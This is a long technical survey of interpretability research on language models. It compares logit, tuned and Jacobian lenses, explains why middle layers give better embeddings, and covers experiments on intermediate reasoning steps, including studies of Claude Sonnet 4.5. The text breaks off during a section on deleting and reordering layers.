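*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens did badly on several models released after GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, unlike in GPT-2, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities in most layers differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of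 KL divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The logit lens works better in later layers. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model they tested, up to 14 billion parameters, the readout became almost entirely family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

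### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded by training a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ converts layer l's coordinates to those of the last layer. The vector bₗ is the same for every input and represents what later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to minimize the readout's KL divergence from the model's final probabilities, while the model stays fixed. The assumption is that a linear map plus a constant can replace all the remaining layers fairly well.

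The lens is trained to match the model's own output, even when that output is wrong. This partly avoids the problem that Hewitt and Liang found with probes, because learning things about language that the model hasn't learned doesn't reduce the lens's training loss. But predicting the model's final output does reduce the loss, whether or not the model has computed that output by the layer being read.

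The tuned lens matched the final output clearly better than the logit lens did. It predicted the next token better at every layer, had much less bias, and gave sensible readouts for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relied on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's readout, removed each one from the model's vectors, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the readout also tended to have a larger effect on the output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the readout but little effect on the output. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they changed the vectors and checked whether the readout and the final output moved in the same direction. Agreement was better in later layers, so the evidence is weakest for the early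 readouts, which are the hardest to interpret.

The tuned lens also gives a measure of a question's difficulty, called prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. In Pythia 12B, questions with greater prediction depth tended to be ones the model had taken longer to learn during training, which is measured without the lens. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with results, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. The remaining layers may still be needed after the top answer stops changing, and testing this requires skipping them.

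### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtained the correction from the model's derivatives instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the output changes for a small change in the j-th number of the input. For each layer, they computed

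Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

where t is the position of the intermediate vector and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens is then

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this becomes the logit lens. The assumption is that a single linear map can approximate what later layers do with a vector, whatever the context.

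The Jacobian lens averages over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a vector's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) instead treated the non-linear parts of a model as constants for one input. This gave a linear map that reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that exact input. The Jacobian lens is less accurate, but its map can be applied to any text.

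The readout ranks the tokens that a vector tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. It isn't strictly a next-token prediction, because the average includes later positions.

### One vector, two readouts

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in the unembedding:

- Paris: (1, 0)
- the: (0, 1)
- Rome: (−1, 0)

An intermediate layer produces the vector (0, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens multiplies this vector by each row and gets logits of 0, 1 and 0.

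Now suppose that later layers, on average, rotate the stream by a quarter turn, so that (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). The matrix for this rotation has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The Jacobian lens applies this matrix before computing the logits, which are then 1, 0 and −1.

| | Vector it reads | Paris | the | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 0) | 67% | 24% | 9% |

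The logit lens ranks "the" highest only because the vector points along the output direction for "the". On average, later layers rotate that direction onto the output direction for "Paris". If they do this to this particular vector, the Jacobian lens describes it better. But in a text about Italy, attention might bring in information that makes the model answer "Rome", and then neither lens would predict the output well.

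A quarter turn is an extreme case. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the coordinates in real models probably change less than this.

The reliability of the average Jacobian depends on how the layer's vectors are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if the vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear approximation to the later layers. For other distributions, the two can differ. Suppose h is a single number and the later layers turn it into h³, so the Jacobian is the derivative, 3h². If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h takes only the values 1 and −1, the average derivative is still 3, but h³ equals h, so the best-fitting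 line has a slope of 1.

Even the best line may fit badly; in the Gaussian case, it leaves 40% of the variance of h³ unexplained. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B and found that both grow with distance from the output. They also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the influence that the Jacobian measures. Building the lens from only the most influential 10 to 20% of positions made it much better at finding a model's intermediate steps.

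### Common words first

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how readouts change with depth. It applies the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and records the top-ranked token at each layer and how common that token is.

Early readouts were mostly very common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Across the four models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of first-layer readouts that were among the ten most common tokens changed by the final layer, as did nearly all of those outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".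 In their explanation, early layers have little context, so the model defaults to the words that are most frequent overall.

Further tests used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt included four worked examples. In the first half of the network, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D for MMLU) became the highest-ranked in the readout. The later layers changed their order.

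A causal test supported this division without using a lens. The researchers took the vector at the answer position while the model was judging a film review and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it past a certain depth, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". In three of the models, the switch came at about the layer where the permitted answers had filled the top ranks of the readout. In Llama3-8B the two depths differed, partly because the readout for film reviews included "neutral", which wasn't an option.

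Another case study covered facts whose answers take several tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This is plausible, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. The first token also emerged later than one-token answers, which appeared at around layer 15. However, this second difference disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact, so it may not apply to longer answers in general.

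Gupta and colleagues also found that when the final prediction is a word such as "the", it becomes the top-ranked word at around layer 5, whereas nouns and verbs take until about layer 20. They interpret this as easier words needing less computation. The measure can't establish that on its own, because if early readouts are mostly common words whatever the text, common words will appear to be settled early whenever they match the final prediction.

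### Does the model make these guesses, or does the lens?

A readout from an early layer can look like a statistical guess even if the model computes no such guess. If the layer's vector contains almost no information about the next token, a tuned lens does best by giving every token its average probability, so common words rank highest.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose one text produces the vector (0.1, 0) and another produces (−0.1, 0). The logit lens ranks "Paris" slightly ahead for the first text and "Rome" slightly ahead for the second, each with a probability of 37%. Suppose a tuned lens leaves the vectors unchanged except for adding b = (0, 2), because "the" is the most common output. It then gives "the" a probability of 79% for both texts, and "the" ranks first entirely because of b.

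Gurnee and colleagues found something very similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix Aₗ was close to the identity, and removing bₗ made the readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens at these depths therefore comes from bₗ, which is the same for every text. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there, which is slightly too strong, since the vector is still part of the sum.

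Gupta and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two checks. The first compared each token's average probability in the tuned lens's early readouts with its average probability in the model's final output, and the two matched. This is weak evidence, because a lens that ignored the vector and always gave the average output would also pass. For the second, better check, they trained a new lens in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on training. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so training had not simply overfitted to that word. But other common words kept their full influence, and if they share directions with "the" in the unembedding, they could have raised its probability too.

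A biased lens could favour common words only in early layers. In later layers the vector contains more information about the next token, so the constant bₗ has less effect on which token ranks first. Finding the effect only in early layers therefore doesn't rule out a biased lens either, contrary to their further argument.

With the logit lens, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that the readouts from these early layers were mostly rare tokens, which they attribute to a failure to decode the vectors. The output step can also favour common words by itself. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that in GPT-2, a constant in this step, which both the logit and Jacobian lenses include, had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the constant worsened the logit lens's score at the first layer from rank 43 to rank 910.

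So the finding that common words come first describes well what one can infer about the output from an early vector. It is much weaker evidence that the model starts with "the" and then corrects it. To show that, one would have to remove the supposed guess from an early layer and find that later layers behave differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that tokens from the logit lens show at most what one can recover from a vector, which may differ from what the model uses.

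The readouts of permitted answers are better supported, because the copying experiment changed the model's behaviour at about the depth that the lens suggested. Later readouts can also contain an answer that the model doesn't go on to give. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts with wrong worked examples. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the readout was most accurate at an intermediate layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. Curth and colleagues found a similar drop in Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest of their main family stories. Accuracy reached 50% in middle layers but was 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in instead of a family relation.

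### Which lens shows the steps in between

When a question takes several steps, a lens that skips to the final answer hides how the model got there. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step that was neither in the text nor the next token. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network.

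The tuned lens can show the final answer early because it is trained to predict the model's output. If an early vector contains enough clues to guess "red", the lens will give "red", even if the model has not yet identified the planet in question. "Mars" did appear in the lens's readouts at some layers, but ranked lower. On two kinds of prompt, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break, the readouts showed almost none of the intermediate steps.

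The Jacobian lens found the most intermediate steps on all six kinds of prompt, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. The prompts tested a different ability, because they were designed so that the correct readout was something other than the next token. The Jacobian lens is therefore the better choice for finding intermediate steps that don't appear in the output, while the tuned lens is better for measuring how early the output becomes predictable.

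The researchers also tested whether the directions the lenses identify affect the model's output. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This was partly expected, because the Jacobian lens is built from derivatives of the model's final vectors. A more specific test is to replace one intermediate step with another, such as Texas with California. In all three model sizes, the answer changed to match the new step more often with the Jacobian lens than with the others. This is good evidence that some of these readouts identify steps the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues later used the lens to study what middle layers hold.

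Outside replications have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In a test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models on which the lens worked. The scoring may also have counted against the lens, since it ranks next tokens poorly even where it finds intermediate steps well.

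### The noisy first third

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts. The Jacobian lens's top tokens there were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. Early layers may hold little that corresponds to words the model could output, because they are still identifying what the text contains, or they may hold such content in a form that one averaged linear map can't read.

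The errors Yan and colleagues found are largest where the readouts are worst, which is a reason to suspect the lens. But an experiment on ambiguous words suggests that the model itself also changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the starting vectors for two countries. In the first third of the network, the model's vector at that position varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, where the lens's readouts also become meaningful, the vector stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. The researchers measured this directly from the vectors, without a lens.

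The lens also worked to some extent in the early layers. When the country was unambiguous, its name began to appear in the readouts after a few layers, but for an even mixture of two countries, neither name appeared until about 38% of the way through the layers. So at least some of the noise in the early readouts seems to reflect the state of the model.

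## What the middle layers hold that the final layer does not

In language models, the middle layers usually provide better embeddings than the last layer. An embedding is a vector that summarises a text for purposes such as search or sorting. Engineers commonly take embeddings from the last layer because they assume it has the best features for any new task, which would be true if representations became richer all the way to the end.

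### Embeddings from every layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 English tasks. Ten were classification tasks, such as working out what a bank's customer wants. Nine involved comparing the meanings of sentences, six involved sorting texts into groups, and seven involved ranking texts or spotting matching pairs. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token from the preceding text; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

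On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. With two dozen layers to choose from, the best one will often beat the last partly by luck, so the result for any single task is weaker evidence than it seems. But middle layers also had higher average scores than the last layer across all 32 tasks, where luck matters much less.

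To explain this, they calculated seven measures for each layer. Three (prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank) describe how widely the vectors spread out. Curvature describes how sharply the path turns as it goes from one token's vector to the next. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME describe how stable a text's vector is when the text gains typing errors or stray spaces.

Prompt entropy matters most to their explanation. It takes the vectors of all the tokens in one text as the rows of a matrix Z and finds the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which show how much of the spread lies along each of several independent directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the eigenvalues divided by their total, then

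prompt entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

For a text of two tokens, this gives:

| Token vectors | Shares p₁, p₂ | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 |

In Pythia models, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers have discarded low-level noise but still hold the information that other tasks need.

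The dip in entropy can't be the whole explanation, because middle layers also scored best in BERT, whose entropy stayed high throughout, and in Mamba, whose curves were flatter than Pythia's. The seven measures did correlate with task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M, but that model has only 24 layers, and quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

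In four of the image models they tested (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), by contrast, accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the last layer. Only AIM, which predicts each patch of an image from the patches before it, peaked in the middle, much like iGPT in Doimo's work. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next piece of the input causes the middle peak. BERT is a problem for this explanation too, because it fills in missing words much as BEiT and MAE fill in missing patches.

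### Which vectors the rest of the network can use

The structure of a transformer suggests a simpler reason. Attention in each block uses the vectors entering that block, at the current position and earlier ones. No attention follows the last block, so each vector it outputs affects only the prediction at its own position. Training therefore doesn't encourage that vector to hold information the prediction doesn't need. This is roughly the language-model equivalent of neural collapse, in which a classifier discards the differences between images of the same class.

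Middle layers can hold facts that the model will need for later tokens as well as the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in a commentary that Anthropic invited on its study of middle layers. At the token "Jordan", the last layer has to predict "plays". A few tokens later the model will need "basketball", and attention can fetch it only from the earlier layers at "Jordan". Which fact the model will need depends on the words after "Jordan", so at that token it retrieves several, including "Chicago".

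The argument also applies to BERT, whose last vectors go only to the output step too. It is less helpful for the image models. ViT was trained on the same labels that the ImageNet test uses, so its last layer should do well, but BEiT and DINOv2 were not trained on those labels.

### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An embedding score shows that a layer is useful but not what it contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines what the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contain with the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that a vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth.

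They divided the network into three regions, with boundaries at about 38 and 92. The paper calls these the sensory, workspace and motor regions, on an analogy with human consciousness that The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* attacks as unfalsifiable. Four statistics change at about the same depths:

| Statistic | Before 38 | 38 to 92 | After 92 |
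|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top-ranked word is the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens's directions occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few scores stand out from the rest. It is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve. If 100 words out of 1,000 score 1 and the others score 0, the excess kurtosis is 5.1, and if only 10 words score 1, it is 95. The rise near 38 therefore means that the lens starts to give a few words much higher scores than the rest.

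The third statistic distinguishes content that persists across positions from content tied to individual tokens. A sentence's topic usually stays the same even though the next token changes at every position. If the same word ranks first for several positions in a row, the layer is probably representing something like the topic.

The late boundary is better supported than the early one, because the readouts in the last few layers turn into next-token predictions, as the output step requires. The early boundary could be partly an artifact of the lens. According to the fourth statistic, the lens's directions for different words occupy only a few dimensions before 38, so the lens would separate words poorly there even if the layer represented them clearly. Gurnee and colleagues found more gradual transitions in some models and point out that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries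 look sharper than they are.

The model's weights alone provide one sign of the early boundary. Around that depth, the directions in which MLP neurons write connect to the attention weights somewhat more strongly than random directions do, and the effect disappears soon afterwards. The experiment that replaces a country's name with a mixture of two countries provides better evidence.

### Settling on one country

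The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. If e_A and e_B are the starting vectors of two countries, the mixture is

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured at each layer where the resulting vector h lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed countries, h_B and h_A:

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure country B and 1 for pure country A. In early layers, a mixture with 40% of country A gave a share of about 0.4. From about layer 38 onward, the switch between countries is abrupt, so the share jumps from near 0 to near 1.

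The researchers also looked at the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, where the average across sentences favoured neither country. In early layers, the shares for individual sentences clustered around 0.5. By the middle of the network, the part of the vector along the lens's directions for the two countries was nearly always close to one country or the other, while the rest of the vector was often still in between. In later layers, the rest of the vector split in the same way. So the model treated the same mixture as one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

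The change takes several layers. The increase in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90% fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so layer 38 is near the end of a fairly quick process.

These results may not carry over to ordinary text, because half-and-half vectors don't normally occur in a model, and the model may just push an unusual vector towards a more typical one. The test also covers only identifying a country, so other kinds of middle-layer content, such as the topic of a paragraph or the steps of a calculation, may start at a different point.

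### Arithmetic during a copying task

In the clearest example of content that the last layer lacks, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. They then applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly".

The top words in the earlier readouts included "arithmetic" and "math". Deeper in the network, "nine" appeared, then "seven", along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers, "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying, replaced all of these. The model never wrote "nine" or "seven", so the readouts weren't predictions of its next words.

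Without any mention of the task, such content almost never appeared. In a control experiment, telling the model to concentrate on the target had only slightly more effect than merely mentioning it in the prompt. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant made it appear less often, but telling the model not to think about it had about the same effect as merely mentioning it.

In a longer calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate result 21 ranked first in the lens readout at around depth 71, 42 ranked first about eight points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers. Copying activations between runs affected the answer at the same depths, so the order in the readout matched the order in which the model used the numbers.

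The middle layers hold a limited amount of such content at any one token. When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals together, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. With citrus fruits and the arithmetic problem, the two shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The model could still do both, but mostly at different tokens, and the answer to the problem appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

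Similarly, when the model read a list of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of them at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the readouts filled with animals, including many that the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category through its members, so the number of words in a readout overstates the number of separate ideas.

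### A tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a layer this content takes up by approximating each activation vector as a sum of positive multiples of a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. These directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did.

A sparse autoencoder gave some idea of what the rest contains. Most of the directions it found did not correspond to a small set of words. They tended to track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the variable in a loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

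As Lampinen and colleagues found with easy and hard features, a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. The researchers tested this with 90 questions that each had an unstated middle step. They found a vector for the step without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this vector into a part made of word directions, which held roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

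Replacing only the word part with that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. Replacing only the remainder did so in 28%, and the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the word part at later layers. So for this kind of question, the answer depends mostly on the small word part, and the larger remainder affects it mainly by changing the word part at later layers.

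Some tasks don't need the direction that represents a concept in the middle layers. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do this, the model must use another representation of the passage's language that the swap didn't change.

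The contrast was even sharper for line lengths. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the readouts, although it broke its own lines at about the right length. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

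### Removing the content

The swaps change one concept at a time. For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers. To avoid deleting the answer, they kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of a set of two-step questions correctly, but under heavy ablation its accuracy fell to near zero. Ablation harmed its continuation of ordinary text much less, and the model usually stayed fluent even where its prediction changed. In those places, it often lost details specific to the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

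The damage varied widely across fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a given passage. Scores fell much more on translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and trivia questions, to well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation. Ablation hurt scores on school mathematics problems far less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

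Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The mathematics result fits well, since a model that writes down "42" has less need to hold it in a middle layer. The trivia result fits less well. Many trivia questions, like many MMLU questions, need only one fact, but the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing a letter. The ablation may therefore also damage the model's ability to put an answer into words, particularly when those words are related to the directions the researchers removed. The task of finding an answer in a passage can't show whether this happens, because there the model can copy the words.

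### From the question to the answer

Layers within the long middle region differ from one another. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports a sharp change about two thirds of the way through each of three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5). The main task was calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two months from January is".

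They changed either the question or the answer, one layer at a time. To change the question, they added the average difference between "February" and "January" vectors to the model's vector at the word "January". To change the answer, they added a different vector at the last token of the prompt: the average difference between the model's vectors on prompts it answered with "April" and on prompts it answered with "March". The effect is the change in the model's preference for April, measured as the April logit minus the March logit. For example, if the logits for March and April are 8 and 5 before the change and 6 and 7 after it, the preference goes from −3 to 1, so the effect is 4.

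Changing the question worked only in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the answer worked mainly in the last third. Questions about days of the week and hours on a clock gave the same pattern, with the switch at nearly the same depth. Haim and McNamee describe this as a transition from processing the context to forming a prediction.

Where they intervened explains part of the switch. Once attention has moved the month to the last token, changing the vector at "January" can't affect the answer, whatever the later layers compute. The experiment therefore shows by what point the information has moved more clearly than it shows a change in the kind of computation.

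They also changed the direction and length of a vector separately. In the late layers, changing only the direction at the last token was enough to change the answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any depth, which makes sense near the output, where the last layer norm removes most differences in length.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that the same content has different uses at different depths, because it changes the same concept in both cases. The prompts implied a country without naming it, such as France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" between depths 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between depths 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely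 to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The model evidently uses the concept at the earlier depth to work out what to say, and at the later depth to say it.

### What the lens could be missing or creating

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't show a concept's full name if the tokenizer splits that name. It showed "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". This may also explain some failed swaps. Swapping one country for another in questions about countries gave the new country's answer in 42 of 48 attempts, but swapping number words at the same strength never worked. Either the model handles small numbers outside this content, or its directions for them don't match the lens's. If many concepts have no single-token name, the figure of 10% of the variance is too low.

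Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens to avoid this problem. They had Claude write passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words, averaged the model's vectors at the end of the passages, and found the direction that best distinguished each word from the others. With this lens, they could read "photosynthesis" as a whole word. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this lens sometimes showed the answer without the intermediate steps.

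Nanda's replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. At the ends of ambiguous lines, such as a line of verse that could be prose, the readouts contained tokens meaning "what does it mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, but it suggests that middle layers hold more abstract content than a lens restricted to English words would show.

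Another worry is that the lens's construction guarantees its results. The lens ranks vectors by their effect on the words a model says, so we should expect the model to be able to report what the lens finds. This ranking doesn't guarantee that the model also uses this content in silent reasoning, but the model does use it in some cases. For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and swapping "spider" for "ant" in its middle layers changes the answer to "6".

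This could still happen just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same layers. But in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective in some of the prompts the replication examined. Nanda regards the lens as a rough approximation to a real working memory, more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

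The three regions have weaker outside support than the hidden steps do. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports an objection from the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel that open-weight models show no clear division into three when tested with Anthropic's own code. Hoel also objects that the older logit lens already finds much of the same content, as the researchers acknowledge. This is a fair criticism of the method's novelty, but the overlap makes the content less likely to be an artefact of the Jacobian lens. The missing boundaries are a more serious problem for the claim that language models in general have three regions. They don't conflict with Nanda's more positive results, because a model can hold intermediate steps in its middle layers without starting or stopping abruptly at a particular depth.

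## Do later layers build new features or refine the prediction?

A language model's answer can often be read out well before its last layer. The remaining layers might still be building features that the readout doesn't show, or they might be making small corrections to an estimate already in the residual stream, which is known as iterative refinement. Both would bring the readout closer to the final answer, so readouts alone can't distinguish between them. Researchers therefore skip layers, change their order, and compare shallow models with deep ones.

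### What each hypothesis predicts

If later layers build on earlier ones, skipping an earlier layer should change what a later one computes, and swapping the two should make the prediction much worse. A deeper model should also have features that a shallower one lacks. If layers only refine an estimate, skipping one should have little effect on the prediction, neighbouring layers should be interchangeable, and a deeper model should make the same changes in smaller steps.

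Refinement can itself work in two ways. A layer can correct whatever error the earlier layers left, or it can make its own contribution regardless of what they did. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and two layers bring it to 6. In each of these three networks, the first layer normally adds 4 and the second adds 2:

| What the second layer does | Result if the first layer is skipped | Result if the layers are swapped | Second layer's contribution without the first |
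|---|---|---|---|
| Builds: adds half the current value | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Corrects: moves halfway from the current value to 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Contributes independently: always adds 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In the correcting network, the first layer follows the same rule as the second. Order matters only in the building network. The last column shows how the two kinds of refinement differ, since a correcting layer does more when an earlier layer is missing, but an independent layer does the same as before.

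### Where iterative refinement came from

The idea that layers refine earlier estimates began as an explanation of residual image networks. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that the usual account of ever more abstract features didn't fit several recent findings about networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. They proposed that a group of successive layers refines its estimates of the same features instead of computing a new representation at each layer. In this account, a later group can still build new features from those of an earlier group.

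In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted some layers from trained ResNets and reordered others. Removing a single block or shuffling neighbouring blocks usually did little harm, whereas deleting layers from convolutional networks without residual connections made them fail. Without residual connections, deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it has never received, while deleting a residual block only leaves out one of the many additions to the representation.

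Veit and colleagues explained this by treating the network as a collection of paths. With two blocks,

h₂ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₀ + g₁(h₀))

If g₂ is linear, the last term splits in two, and the input reaches the output by four paths: through neither block, through either one alone, or through both. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them but leaves the rest working. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient during training came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the split is exact only for linear blocks. For example, ReLU(3 − 1) is 2, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−1) is 3. The paths are therefore a helpful but not literal description of a real network.

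### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions.

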